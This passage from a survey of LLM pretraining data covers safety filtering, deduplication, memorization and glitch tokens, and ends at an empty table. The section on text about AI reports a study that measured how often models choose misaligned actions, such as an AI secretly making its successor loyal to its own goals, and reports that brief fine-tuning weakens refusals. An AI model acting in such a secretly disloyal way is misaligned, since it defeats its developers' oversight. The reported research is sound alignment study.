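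They also tested whether the filtered models could still learn to refuse, by training each model to decline health questions and answer ordinary ones. The model with medical tokens removed declined health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, without declining noticeably more of the ordinary ones. Filtering documents to remove the same knowledge had the opposite effect, and the resulting model declined ordinary questions almost as often as health questions.

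### When removing toxic text backfires

Longpre and colleagues found that removing toxic text made models worse at recognizing toxicity, but those models had no safety training. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied how toxic pretraining data affects later attempts to make a model less toxic. They trained 1-billion-parameter models on a fixed amount of text from C4 plus varying amounts of posts from the forum 4chan, which made up between 0% and 25% of the total. They trained two models on each mixture, then applied several methods for reducing toxicity.

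The table shows the toxicity scores, from 0 to 100, that an automatic classifier gave the models' continuations of one set of prompts. Preference training teaches a model from pairs of better and worse answers. Steering shifts the model's internal activity away from a pattern associated with toxicity as the model generates text.

| Method applied after pretraining | No 4chan text | 10% 4chan text |
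|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Instruction to avoid toxicity | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Training on example answers | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| Preference training | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

The 4chan text made the untreated model more toxic, but every method of reducing toxicity worked better on it. The advantage ranged from less than two points for training on example answers to 20 points for weak steering. Strong steering gave the most striking score, but it damaged the 4chan model's general ability to predict text more than the other model's. Weak steering did very little damage to either model, so it is the fairer comparison. When 4chan text made up more than 10% of the pretraining data, the benefit of steering began to shrink.

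Li and colleagues think that a model trained on more toxic text represents toxicity more distinctly, so developers can suppress it by adjusting the model's internal activity, a method called steering, without disturbing other abilities. Simple classifiers that detect toxicity from this activity were about one percentage point more accurate in a model trained on 25% 4chan text than in one trained without it. That difference is small for the large effect it is meant to explain, but accuracy improved more in the parts of the model where it was highest, which are the parts steering adjusts. Under strong steering, 46% of 200 adversarial prompts succeeded against the model trained without 4chan text and 38.5% against the model trained with it, a gap of 15 prompts that could be due to chance.

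The experiment compares two extremes. C4 had already been filtered with a blocklist, and 4chan is far more abusive than the average web page. The results give reason to doubt that removing all toxic text is best, but they don't show how much toxic text an ordinary web corpus should contain.

Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, found a similar problem with refusals. They scored web text for safety from 0 (safest) to 5 and trained models of 1.7 billion parameters on different selections. All the models then received the same training to follow instructions and decline harmful requests, after which they rarely complied with such requests. Next, the team trained them briefly on school math problems, as a business might when adapting a model. This weakened the refusals, but by different amounts:

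| Text used in pretraining | Harmful requests that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered web text | 38.8% |
| Only text with a safety score of 0 | 43.8% |
| Also unsafe text rewritten with context and warnings | 33.6% |
| Also dialogues that refuse harmful requests | 25.1% |
| Also educational text on why the harmful content is wrong | 20.0% |

Training on only the safest text left the model five points worse than training on everything. According to Maini and colleagues, this happened because the model had never seen unsafe material and so had not learned how to respond to it. The rewritten text covers scores 1 to 3, and the last two additions draw on the most harmful text, scored 4 and 5. The team's full method also inserted a warning marker into unsafe text during pretraining. The finished model could then avoid continuations likely to lead to that marker, and the success rate fell to 8.4%.

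The gains from adding text are larger and more consistent than the loss from filtering, which was measured in only one comparison. Each row adds to the one before, so the table can't show how well the educational text would have worked alone. The strict selection also discarded a lot of harmless text about sensitive subjects such as history, which may have contributed to the worse result.

### Text about AI systems

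Web text also describes how AI systems behave, in news stories, safety research and science fiction. A model trained to act as an AI assistant could draw on those descriptions. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tested this with four models of 6.9 billion parameters. The first, the baseline, was the unfiltered model from *Deep Ignorance*. The second was trained on data filtered with keyword lists, which removed most discussion of AI, along with negative portrayals of other intelligent nonhuman characters. The removed text made up about 9% of the pretraining data. The other two were trained on unfiltered text plus generated documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems behaved badly for one model and well for the other.

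The team then presented the models with 4,174 situations, each with two possible actions. In one, an AI designing its successor could make the successor loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the AI's own goals. The generated documents described situations like 2,671 of these. The team held back the other 1,503 to test whether any effect carried over to new situations.

| Pretraining text | Misaligned choices, situations covered by the documents | Misaligned choices, held-back situations |
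|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Unfiltered, plus AI behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Unfiltered, plus AI behaving well | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples had by far the largest effect, and it carried over to the held-out questions. The bad examples had a small effect that did not carry over. A model choosing at random would pick the misaligned action half the time, so the baseline of 45% may reflect weak preferences more than a tendency to misbehave. The filtered model's lower rate is still evidence that ordinary web text about AI makes a model more likely to choose misaligned actions.

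Part of the difference remained after post-training. When the prompt also included an instruction to be helpful, harmless and honest, the unfiltered model chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, while the model trained on good examples chose it 9% of the time. The model trained on bad examples did better than the unfiltered one at this stage, much as the 4chan models did in Li and colleagues' work. Adding the good examples only in the last 1% of training worked almost as well as including them throughout, so a developer could apply the method to an existing model.

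The good examples lowered average benchmark scores by two to four points. In the version that used them throughout, accuracy on a test of physical common sense fell from 66% to 55%. Tice and colleagues could run each mixture only once, so some of the decline may be due to chance. Their questions also have the model choose between two actions, and a model that chooses well could act differently during a long task with real tools. The post-training data dealt mainly with misuse and toxicity, so training aimed at deception or power-seeking might have narrowed the gap.

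### Knowledge and dispositions

O'Brien and colleagues suggest why filtering worked for biology but backfired for toxicity. Detailed scientific knowledge comes from a small set of documents, and a model that wasn't trained on them can't easily reconstruct it. A disposition, such as rudeness or willingness to help with a crime, requires no particular facts, so a model can pick it up from many kinds of text or from a few examples in a prompt.

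They tested this on two models from *Safety Pretraining*, one trained on unfiltered text and one on text filtered for toxic and harmful material. The filtered model was only slightly harder to corrupt with further training and much easier to manipulate with a prompt full of harmful examples. This fits their explanation, though both models were small and came from a different team than the biology models, so they differed from those models in more than the kind of content removed.

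To explain the refusal results, Rathi and Radford suggest that a model with no medical knowledge can learn to decline medical questions because their vocabulary is unfamiliar. Insults usually consist of words that the model has seen in harmless sentences, so it needs examples of abuse to recognize them. In support of this explanation, their filtered models could distinguish medical from nonmedical text almost as well as an unfiltered model but had trouble telling neurology from infectious disease. A developer who removes several subjects from the training data may therefore find it hard to give the model a different rule for each.

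Many of the apparent contradictions arise because studies measure different things. A filtered model could agree to help with a weapon more often and still give useless instructions, so it would look less safe on a test of refusals but safer on a test of dangerous knowledge. The stage of training also matters. Before post-training, removing toxic text or discussion of AI reduced the unwanted behavior in every experiment that measured it. The harm from filtering appeared later, when researchers tried to correct the model or undo its safety training.

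However, knowledge and dispositions are not completely separate. The document filter in Rathi and Radford's experiment targeted knowledge and still disrupted refusals. Researchers also disagree about whether developers should remove harmful examples or keep them with better context. Maini and colleagues found that rewriting unsafe text worked better than dropping it. Tice and colleagues found that adding good examples worked about equally well whether or not they had first removed other discussion of AI. Neither result supports leaving instructions for weapons in the corpus, because added context does not make the instructions less usable.

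Knowledge with both good and bad uses is harder to handle, since removing it also takes it away from doctors and researchers. Rathi and Radford suggest releasing a filtered model to the public and a complete one to trusted users. Their experiments indicate that a developer could make the complete model by training the filtered one on the missing text, using far less compute than starting again. This training would still take a lot of compute for an attacker, who would also have to find the text.

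## Removing duplicates

A lot of text on the web is repeated. Newspapers print the same agency reports, software projects copy the same licenses, and travel sites fill one template with thousands of place names. A harmful-content filter evaluates each document on its own, but deduplication compares documents with one another. It therefore affects how often a text appears in the training data, as well as whether the text appears at all.

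Simple methods miss much of the repeated text in training data. Google removed repeated passages when it built C4, but Lee, Ippolito and colleagues found a 61-word sentence of wedding advice that still occurred 61,036 times in the dataset (*Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, 2021).

### Exact matches

A hash function turns a text of any length into a short number. Identical texts always get the same number, and different texts almost never share one, so a program can find exact copies by comparing hashes. *CCNet* (2019) does this for paragraphs. It converts letters to lowercase, replaces numbers with a placeholder, strips punctuation and accents, computes a 64-bit hash, and deletes any paragraph whose hash has already occurred. Repeated paragraphs made up 70% of the text in a snapshot. Deleting them also removed English boilerplate from pages in other languages, which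 made the next step, language identification, more reliable.

Storing billions of hashes takes a lot of memory. A Bloom filter uses less by recording texts in a long row of bits that all start at 0. For each text, several hash functions each pick a position in the row, and the program sets those bits to 1. If all the bits for a later text are already 1, the program treats that text as a repeat. Occasionally, different earlier texts have set all the bits for a new text, and the program deletes it by mistake. Gowtham and colleagues compared deduplication methods by how well the resulting models performed. They chose a Bloom filter, which used little memory and did about as well as a Bloom filter combined with MinHash, while MinHash alone did worse.

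Comparing hashes of whole documents misses copies that differ by even one character. Lee and colleagues used a suffix array to find passages shared by otherwise different documents. They joined all the documents into one long sequence, took every suffix (the text from a given position to the end), and sorted the suffixes alphabetically. For "banana", the sorted list is "a", "ana", "anana", "banana", "na", "nana". The neighbors "ana" and "anana" both begin with "ana", so "ana" must occur twice. Suffixes that begin with the same passage always end up next to each other, so a single pass through the list finds the repeated passages.

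Lee and colleagues deleted repeated passages of at least 50 tokens. This removed 7.2% of the tokens in C4 and 19.4% of those in RealNews, a collection of news articles. The rest of each document stays in the corpus, sometimes with a gap in the middle of an argument. They warn that the deleted passage could be just the attribution, so that a model learns the content without its source.

### Near matches with MinHash

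MinHash finds documents that share most of their wording. Using 5-grams, which are runs of five consecutive words, the similarity *s* of two documents is the number of distinct 5-grams that occur in both, divided by the number that occur in either. A billion documents form about 500 million billion pairs, far too many to compare directly.

The program instead applies a hash function to all the 5-grams in a document and keeps only the smallest result. Every 5-gram that occurs in either of two documents is equally likely to have the smallest hash overall. The program keeps the same number for both documents exactly when that 5-gram occurs in both, so the probability that the two numbers match is *s*.

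A single number is too unreliable, so the program repeats this with many hash functions and sorts the results into *b* buckets of *r* numbers each. Two documents match if all the numbers agree in at least one bucket. The probability of a match follows in three steps:

- All *r* numbers in a given bucket agree with probability *s*ʳ.
- No bucket agrees completely with probability (1 − *s*ʳ)ᵇ.
- At least one bucket agrees completely with probability 1 − (1 − *s*ʳ)ᵇ.

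In *The FineWeb Datasets*, Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024) used 14 buckets of 8 numbers to remove duplicates from the English corpus FineWeb. Two documents with a similarity of 0.7 match in a given bucket with probability 0.7⁸, or about 0.058, and in at least one of the 14 buckets with probability 1 − (1 − 0.058)¹⁴, or about 0.56. Lee and colleagues used 450 buckets of 20, then ran a slower check on each match. The table compares the two settings before that check.

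| Similarity | Chance of a match, 14 buckets of 8 | Chance of a match, 450 buckets of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5% | 0.04% |
| 0.7 | 56% | 30% |
| 0.75 | 77% | 76% |
| 0.8 | 92% | 99.5% |
| 0.9 | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

Using more hashes makes the cutoff sharper but takes more computation. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) reports that using 10 hashes removed fewer documents and produced worse models than using 9,000. FineWeb matched RefinedWeb's benchmark performance with 112 hashes, so the sharpest cutoff may not be necessary.

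FineWeb's setting almost always matches two copies of a software license that differ only in the year and the owner's name. A 170-word license contains 166 5-grams. If the year and name take up three consecutive words, changing them alters at most seven 5-grams in each copy. If all seven change, the copies share 159 of their 173 distinct 5-grams, a similarity of 0.92.

MinHash removes copied wording but leaves repeated information alone if the wording differs. For example, if two reporters independently write 400-word articles about the same fire and both quote the same 40-word statement, the articles share 36 of 756 distinct 5-grams. Their similarity is about 0.05, so they almost never match. If one newspaper instead prints a 600-word agency report in full and another prints only its first 400 words, the similarity is 0.66 and the chance of a match is about 42%.

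The similarity between two pages also depends on the length of the n-grams. *SlimPajama-DC* (2023) describes a corpus deduplicated using 13-grams and a similarity cutoff of 0.8. If two pages use the same template but differ in one word out of every 20, their similarity is 0.6 with 5-grams and about 0.2 with 13-grams, because each changed word appears in more of the longer n-grams. The same cutoff can therefore identify quite different sets of duplicates when the n-gram lengths differ.

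After finding the matches, most pipelines group them into clusters and keep one document from each. If documents A and B both match C, all three join the same cluster, even if A and B don't match each other. Most of the clusters Lee and colleagues found in C4 were pairs, but one had 250,933 documents.

### Matches in meaning

Embedding-based deduplication compares documents by meaning. A trained model converts each document into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that documents with similar meanings get similar lists. The program groups nearby documents and, where documents are closer together than a chosen cutoff, keeps only one. This can catch paraphrases and translations, but it requires running a neural network on every document, and a loose cutoff can remove one of two reports that disagree about what happened.

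| Method | License with a new owner | Shortened agency report | Two independent reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hash of whole document | Keeps both | Keeps both | Keeps both |
| Suffix array, 50 tokens | Deletes most of one copy | Deletes the shared text from one copy | Deletes the shared statement from one if it is long enough |
| MinHash, FineWeb's setting | Removes one | Removes one about 42% of the time | Keeps both |
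| Document embeddings | Removes one | Probably removes one | Depends on the cutoff |

Documents with the same meaning may count as duplicates for some models but not others. *Scale Dependent Data Duplication* (Kazdan, Levi and colleagues, 2026) argues that such documents, including translations, act more like exact copies as models become more capable. If so, a corpus that is clean enough for a small model may be repetitive for a large one. However, evidence suggests that word-for-word memorization depends mainly on shared wording.

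### Copying from the training text

To test the effect of deduplication, Lee and colleagues trained three 1.5-billion-parameter models: one on C4 as Google released it, one on C4 without near-duplicate documents, and one on C4 without repeated 50-token passages. Each model then generated 100,000 texts without a prompt. The team counted the tokens in passages of at least 50 tokens copied word for word from the training text.

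| Training text | Copied tokens after one pass | Copied tokens after two passes |
|---|---|---|
| Original C4 | 1.926% | 1.571% |
| Near-duplicate documents removed | 0.189% | 0.264% |
| Repeated passages removed | 0.138% | 0.168% |

After one pass through the data, deduplication cut copying by a factor of 10 to 14. The models trained on deduplicated text also predicted new text at least as well as the one trained on the original, despite training on less text. The comparison includes only one model of this size for each version of the data, but a tenfold difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

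In *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022) gave GPT-Neo models the beginnings of passages from their training text and checked whether the models produced the next 50 tokens exactly. Each doubling of the number of copies of a passage in the training text raised the share completed by roughly the same number of percentage points. Given 150 tokens of context, the 2.7-billion-parameter model completed 53.6% of the passages that occurred 100 times. The share was also higher for larger models and longer prompts.

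This comparison is between different passages in the same model, and passages that occur often may be easier to predict for reasons other than repetition. To estimate this effect, Carlini and colleagues gave the same prompts to GPT-2, which had trained on other data. GPT-2 completed about 6% of them, compared with 40% for a GPT-Neo model of similar size, so most of the copying reflected memorization. In T5, another family of models, many of the passages that occurred about 140 times were mostly whitespace, which made them easier to complete than some that occurred more often.

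Carlini and colleagues also retested the models that Lee and colleagues trained. For passages that occurred fewer than 35 times in the original C4, removing exact repeats cut successful completions from 3.6% to 1.2%. The reduction was threefold rather than tenfold, but this test was different because it prompted the models with their own training text. For passages that occurred more than about 100 times, deduplication did not help. Carlini and colleagues suspect that the methods missed many near copies of these passages.

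Near copies of a passage can also help a model memorize it. Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2026), in *The mosaic memory of large language models*, continued the pretraining of four small models on text containing altered copies of artificial 100-token passages. They measured how well an observer could tell which passages a model had seen, then calculated how many exact copies would have had the same effect. A near copy counted as much as 0.8 of an exact copy. It counted as 0.60 to 0.65 with 10 tokens replaced at random positions, and as 0.13 to 0.19 with 50 replaced.

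Paraphrases by other language models counted for only 0.13 to 0.34, and those that reused more of the original wording counted for more. This seems to conflict with treating documents with the same meaning as duplicates, but Shilov and colleagues measured memory of particular passages, while Kazdan and colleagues were concerned with how much new information a document adds to training. A paraphrase could add little new information for a capable model and still not help it recite the original. Shilov and colleagues also note that larger models trained from scratch might behave differently.

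The same researchers looked for near copies in SlimPajama, a corpus already deduplicated with MinHash. They chose 100 passages that each occurred about 1,000 times. On average, each had about 4,000 more near copies that differed by at most 14 edits. Many came from templates, such as the Wikipedia articles on French municipalities. Removing exact repeats of 50 tokens would still have left thousands of looser near copies per passage. The chosen passages were already common, so the figures don't describe typical text, but more than 700,000 passages in the corpus occur at least 1,000 times.

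The duplicates left behind may explain why deduplication sometimes does little to reduce how much training text can be extracted from a model. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023) examines Pythia, a family of open models that includes versions trained on deduplicated data. Researchers could extract only slightly less training text in total from these versions, and they attribute this to deduplication that was too coarse.

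### Private and copyrighted text

The paired runs are indirect evidence about privacy, because they mostly measure copying in general. Lee and colleagues counted a copied phone number the same way as a common phrase or a famous quotation, and much of the copied text they saw was fairly harmless. The retraining experiments that Gan and colleagues summarize are more direct evidence, because they tested attacks meant to recover private data. Together, these results give good reason to expect that removing duplicates reduces leaks of personal information that appears on many pages.

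Deduplication offers less protection for information that appears only once. Carlini and colleagues found that the models they studied rarely memorized such text, but the survey *Privacy Issues in Large Language Models* (2023) cites several studies in which models memorized text with little or no duplication. Deduplication cannot remove the only copy of a medical record, and Lee and colleagues say that developers should keep such material out of the training data.

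The evidence on copyrighted text is more indirect. Stanford AI Lab's *What is verbatim memorization?* describes The New York Times's December 2023 lawsuit against OpenAI, which included a 127-page exhibit of GPT-4 reproducing large parts of Times articles when given their opening sentences. The exhibit shows that GPT-4 reproduced the articles, but outsiders don't know how many copies of each were in its training data. None of the paired runs compared how often a model reproduces copyrighted works with and without deduplication. Deduplication probably reduces copying of these works too, except for passages that remain in the data as quotations on thousands of otherwise different pages.

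The closest controlled test used copyright traps, artificial passages that an author can hide in a work to find out later whether a model trained on it. In *Mosaic Memory*, Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2024) put traps in 100 public-domain books, with 10 copies of one trap per book, and trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model on them. They scored how well a test could separate these traps from ones the model had never seen, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The score was 0.90 for identical copies, 0.87 when 4 of the 100 tokens differed in each copy, and 0.59 for a trap that occurred only once. Deduplication that removes 50-token repeats would usually miss the altered copies if the four changes were spread out. The experiment shows that a work can leave a clear trace in a model even after deduplication, though it measured whether the traps could be detected, not whether the model would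 reproduce them.

### The cost of repetition

Repeated text can also make a model worse at predicting new text. In *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data*, Hernandez, Brown and colleagues at Anthropic (2022) trained models on 100 billion tokens each. In one set of runs, 90% of the tokens came from text the model saw once, and the other 10% from a small sample repeated many times. Repeating 0.1% of the data 100 times made an 800-million-parameter model perform only about as well as a model half its size. Repeating a larger sample a few times did less damage, as did repeating a tiny sample very many times.

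Hernandez and colleagues suspect that the damage peaks when a model can just about memorize the repeated text but needs much of its capacity to do so. The damage was greatest for copying text within a prompt, which they tested with a paragraph from Harry Potter repeated 11 times. When 3% of the training data was repeated the most harmful number of times, some models did only as well on this test as models a third their size. Their general prediction error rose by no more than it would if the models were 15% smaller. The repetition also weakened induction heads, the parts of a model that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and help predict that the same token will follow again. This damage might make a model worse at using information that a user supplies, though the team did not test that directly.

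*Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* (Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with training budgets closer to current practice. The researchers trained models of six sizes, from 34 million to 344 million parameters, on deduplicated text from FineWeb-Edu. The standard budget was 20 tokens per parameter, a common estimate of the most efficient amount, and they also trained most sizes on budgets between a quarter and four times as large. As in the earlier study, 10% of each budget went to repeated documents. The researchers varied only how many times each document occurred, from once to as many as 20,000 times, and tested every model on 150 million unseen tokens.

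For the largest model, the standard budget was about 6.9 billion tokens, of which repeated data made up 690 million. The worst result came from a pool of about 4.5 million tokens repeated roughly 155 times. The smallest model did worst with about 50,000 tokens repeated 1,400 times. Across all sets of runs, the worst repeat count raised the prediction error by 1.0% to 4.2% over a run with no repetition.

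These increases look small, but prediction error falls slowly as developers add computation. The team fitted a curve to its runs without repetition:

*L* = 2.365 + 664,700 × *C*^−0.317

Here *L* is the prediction error and *C* is the amount of computation. For the largest model, the curve gives an error of about 2.93 with all of the computation and about 3.01 with two thirds of it, an increase of less than 3%. The worst repeat count therefore wasted about a third of the computation, although only a tenth of the tokens were repeated. For the smallest model, it wasted 19%.

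Chudnovsky and colleagues confirmed the main finding of Hernandez and colleagues, that damage peaks at an intermediate number of repeats. Hernandez and colleagues had trained every model on the same number of tokens, which was 125 per parameter for the 800-million-parameter model and far more for the smaller ones, so the peak might have depended on the length of training. Chudnovsky and colleagues found that changing the length barely moved it. They also measured damage by estimating wasted computation, which developers can convert directly into money, instead of comparing the model with a smaller one. They did not repeat the tests of copying and induction heads, so the evidence on those still comes from the older study.

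They also offer an explanation for the damage, based on linear regression with some relevant variables hidden from the learner. In every example, the observed and hidden variables are related partly by chance. These chance relationships partly cancel out across independent examples, but they are identical in repeated copies, so the learner fits them as if they were a real pattern. With very many copies of only a few examples, the learner fits those examples exactly, and the harm to everything else levels off. This explanation reproduces the peak without assuming anything specific to language models, but it is too simple to predict the size of the damage in a language model.

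The exact figures are uncertain because each setting had a single run and the curve is based on only six points. The formula for the worst repeat count can't apply to large models, because it falls to one copy at around 60 billion parameters. The finding that it takes fewer repeats to harm larger models is more certain, at least up to 344 million parameters.

Repeating a whole corpus evenly does much less harm. Chudnovsky and colleagues cite earlier work in which up to about four passes through the data were nearly as useful as new text. According to *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026), a model keeps learning something from repeated text, but the repetition also does harm that grows faster than the number of repeats. The harm grows more steeply for larger models and smaller corpora.

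### When removing more makes a model worse

Removing more duplicates can produce a worse model than removing fewer. Penedo and colleagues expected that removing as many as possible would work for FineWeb. They began with 36 trillion tokens from 96 Common Crawl snapshots and ran MinHash across all of them, starting with the newest and checking each older one against those already processed. This left 4 trillion tokens, but a model trained on 350 billion of them scored little better than one trained on text that had not been deduplicated. When they instead deduplicated each snapshot separately, they kept 20 trillion tokens, and models trained on a sample of them scored clearly higher.

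To find out why, the researchers examined a snapshot from 2013. Deduplication across all snapshots had removed about 90% of its text because newer snapshots contained the same pages. They trained one model on the 31 billion tokens that remained and another on 171 billion tokens of the removed text, after deduplicating that text separately. The model trained on the removed text did better. The remaining text contained more advertisements and lists of keywords. Good pages tend to stay online, so crawlers keep finding them, while much of the text that appears only once in ten years of crawling is junk.

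Penedo and colleagues suggest that most of the benefit comes from removing duplicates from clusters of hundreds of thousands of documents, and that removing them from small clusters can do harm. *DataComp-LM* (2024), which describes the DCLM corpus, is consistent with this. The corpus's developers split the data into 100 parts and deduplicated each one separately. A later check found many duplicates across the parts, with no apparent effect on benchmark scores. When the same developers rebuilt RefinedWeb in 16 parts, the result still contained so many duplicates that MinHash would have removed another 45% of the documents.

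FineWeb's experiment is limited because its test models saw little repetition. A page that occurs in all 96 snapshots has 96 copies in the full corpus of 20 trillion tokens, but only about 1.7 on average in a random sample of 350 billion. A model trained on the full corpus would see the page 96 times, which is in the range where Carlini and colleagues found frequent memorization. The benchmarks did not measure memorization, so the result supports deduplicating within snapshots for capability but is not evidence about privacy.

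Other developers still prefer to deduplicate across snapshots. *Gaperon* (2025), a set of English and French models, took its English web text from TxT360, an open corpus. Deduplication across 99 snapshots had removed 80% of that text and left 4.83 trillion tokens. For French, *Gaperon* ran its own two rounds of near-duplicate removal, which reduced 3.5 trillion tokens first to 2 trillion and then to 822 billion.

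As a compromise, Penedo and colleagues deduplicated each language in the multilingual FineWeb2 across all snapshots but recorded how many copies of each remaining document there had been. Deduplication improved benchmark scores in most of the nine test languages. The gains varied widely, with little or none in some languages, and had no clear relation to how much text a language had.

The team then used the recorded counts to bring back some of the repetition, a step it calls rehydration. It grouped documents by their number of copies and measured what share of each group the quality filters rejected. In French and most of the other languages the team checked, the rejection rate was highest among documents with a single copy and those with the most copies. The group with the lowest rejection rate got a weight of 10, so each of its documents appears ten times in the training text. Groups with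 an above-average rejection rate got a weight of 1, and the rest got weights in between. This generally raised benchmark scores, including in languages where deduplication alone had little effect.

TxT360's developers had chosen their weights by hand, repeating documents with 2 to 5 copies three times and those with more than 1,000 copies ten times. Penedo and colleagues object that this gives the most weight to heavily copied text, which they found was lower in quality. Their own method depends on the quality filters, so any bias in those filters also affects the weights. If the filters reject informal writing, rehydration will also make it rarer relative to other text.

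### What the model treats as common

A language model learns how likely a text is from how often it and similar texts occur in training. A hospital's page on treating burns might appear in all 96 snapshots, and a page of advertising keywords in only one. Deduplicating within each snapshot leaves 96 copies of the medical page and one of the advertising page, while deduplicating across all snapshots leaves one of each. Deduplicating across snapshots therefore makes the advertising page 96 times as common relative to the medical page. Rehydration could bring the ratio of medical to advertising copies back up to as much as 10 to 1.

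None of these ratios is correct for every purpose. The number of copies partly reflects what people find worth keeping and linking to, but also how easily a company can generate pages from a template. Deduplication can therefore reduce the influence of spam, but it can also give a widely accepted explanation the same weight as a page that nobody else reprinted. If a developer builds the tokenizer before deduplication, its vocabulary will still reflect the original frequencies.

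The choice of which copy to keep also matters. FineWeb keeps a random document from each cluster. *InfiMM-WebMath-40B* (2024), a corpus of mathematical web pages, keeps the newest version of the page at each web address. This favors current prices and corrected errors, but it loses the page's history and can replace a good article with whatever a new owner has put there. When near copies appeared in both the training and test sets, Lee and colleagues kept the one in the test set, because 4.6% of C4's test documents had a near copy in the training data and could have inflated the scores.

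The choice matters most for templated pages, which can share wording but contain different facts. Two of the near duplicates Lee and colleagues found in C4 were advertisements for flights, one from Halifax to Basel and the other from Maui to Dubrovnik. Losing either advertisement does little harm, but a pipeline that treats articles about small towns the same way could keep one article and drop hundreds about other towns. None of these experiments measured how many such facts a model loses. A developer could check by sampling large clusters of near duplicates, listing the names and numbers that differ within each, and testing those details on models trained with and without deduplication.

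## Why some tokens end up under-trained

Developers usually build a tokenizer's vocabulary from a smaller sample of text than the model trains on. That sample may have gone through less filtering and deduplication, or may come from another project. A string can therefore be frequent enough in the sample to get its own token but hardly occur in the training text. Such a token is under-trained, meaning that the model saw it rarely or never during training. Many under-trained tokens are also glitch tokens, which make a model behave abnormally, for example by producing a completely different word when asked to repeat one.

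### A vocabulary built by hand

Byte-pair encoding starts from the smallest units, usually bytes, and keeps merging the most frequent neighboring pair until the vocabulary reaches a size the developer chose.

Suppose a small sample contains the username "zibo" nine times, "bot" six times, "tin" five times and "boa" twice. The starting vocabulary is the seven letters in these words. The most frequent pair is "b" followed by "o", which occurs 17 times, so the program merges it first. Then "z" followed by "i" and "i" followed by "bo" tie at nine occurrences each, and the program merges "z" and "i" because that pair comes first in the word.

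| Merge | Most frequent pair | Count | New token | Pieces of "zibo" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | b, o | 17 | bo | z, i, bo |
| 2 | z, i | 9 | zi | zi, bo |
| 3 | zi, bo | 9 | zibo | zibo |
| 4 | bo, t | 6 | bot | zibo |

If the developer stops at 11 tokens, the username is a single token, while the ordinary word "tin" still takes three. BPE chooses which units to merge based only on how often they occur together.

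To encode new text, the tokenizer applies the merges in the order it learned them. When it encodes the sample again, "zibo" occurs nine times, "bot" six times, and "bo" twice, in "boa". The token "zi" does not occur, because every "zi" in the sample is merged into "zibo". It stays in the vocabulary because the tokenizer needs it to build "zibo". A model trained on only this sample would never see "zi", but a user could produce it by typing "zinnia".

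GPT-2's vocabulary contains a real example, the username "TheNitromeFan". (This token and many others begin with a space, which the examples here leave out.) GPT-2 numbers its tokens in the order BPE created them. "TheNitrome" is number 42,089 and "TheNitromeFan" is 42,090, so "Fan" must have come after nearly every "TheNitrome" in the sample. If the same is true of the training text, the model almost never receives the shorter token, even if the full username appears thousands of times. Land and Bartolo list "TheNitrome" among GPT-2's under-trained tokens.

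Fragments can be even smaller than a character. Most Chinese characters take three bytes in UTF-8, and BPE may merge the first two before it adds the third. The two-byte token doesn't correspond to any text by itself, and its bytes may appear in training only as part of the complete character's token.

### How a token misses its training

Now suppose the developer builds the vocabulary and then applies a quality filter that removes every page mentioning "zibo". The tokenizer still contains "zibo" and "zi", and the model still has an embedding for each.

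Every embedding starts as a list of random, usually small numbers. At each training step, the model makes predictions on a batch of text, and the training program adjusts the embeddings of the tokens in that batch to reduce the errors. It never adjusts the embedding of "zibo" in this way. Many developers also use weight decay, which shrinks the model's numbers slightly at every step, so an embedding with no other updates drifts toward zero. Without weight decay, it stays near its random starting point. In both cases, the embedding contains almost no information about the word.

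To predict the next token, the model uses a second set of learned numbers to score every token in the vocabulary. Each training step raises the score of the token that came next and lowers the scores of all the others, including tokens that are not in the batch. Since "zibo" never comes next in the training data, the model learns to give it almost no chance. When a user asks the model to repeat "zibo", the model can't recognize the token in the request and has also learned never to produce it.

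Some models, including GPT-2, use the same embedding to represent a token in the input and to compute its probability as the next token. If a token never appears in the training data, training still changes its embedding, but only in ways that make the model less likely to produce it.

Rare tokens have a milder version of the problem. *Train It and Forget It* (2025) notes that their embeddings get fewer updates and tend to stay closer to zero. The paper also tested prompts that were each split into tokens in several ways. The prompts whose results varied most between splits tended to include a token with an unusually small embedding. This is consistent with under-training, although these prompts may also have been harder for other reasons.

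Any preprocessing step can make the model's training text differ from the tokenizer's. An extraction tool may remove page code that was in the tokenizer's sample, and normalization may remove characters, as probably happened with the carriage return in GPT-2. According to *Stop Taking Tokenizers for Granted* (2026), the resulting errors stay in the vocabulary throughout training and use, and developers seldom identify the affected tokens.

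### The SolidGoldMagikarp discovery

In *SolidGoldMagikarp plus prompt generation*, Rumbelow and Watkins (2023) describe noticing the problem by accident while grouping the token embeddings of GPT models by similarity. To see what each group had in common, they looked up the token nearest its center and kept finding the same few odd strings, including "SolidGoldMagikarp". When they asked ChatGPT to repeat that string, it answered "distribute".

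They then asked a version of GPT-3 to repeat each of its 50,257 tokens and gave the ones it failed on to ChatGPT, which also failed on 374 of them. It responded to about 133 with evasions, insults or nonsense. The other 241 were often pieces of familiar words, such as "ignty", which ChatGPT repeated as "sovereignty". These pieces look like the fragments that BPE leaves behind.

Several of the strangest tokens were the usernames of people active in r/counting, a Reddit community whose members count upward, one number per post. Willison's *Examples of weird GPT-4 behavior for the string " davidjl"* reports that one member, davidjl123, had posted there 163,477 times. GPT-4 misread the token "davidjl" as "jndl" or "JDL". *SolidGoldMagikarp III glitch token archaeology*, a follow-up by the same pair, describes other tokens that came from text people rarely read. OpenAI has not said which step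 removed such text, if any did, so the last column of the table gives a step that plausibly could have.

| Tokens | Probable source | Step that could remove the source |
|---|---|---|
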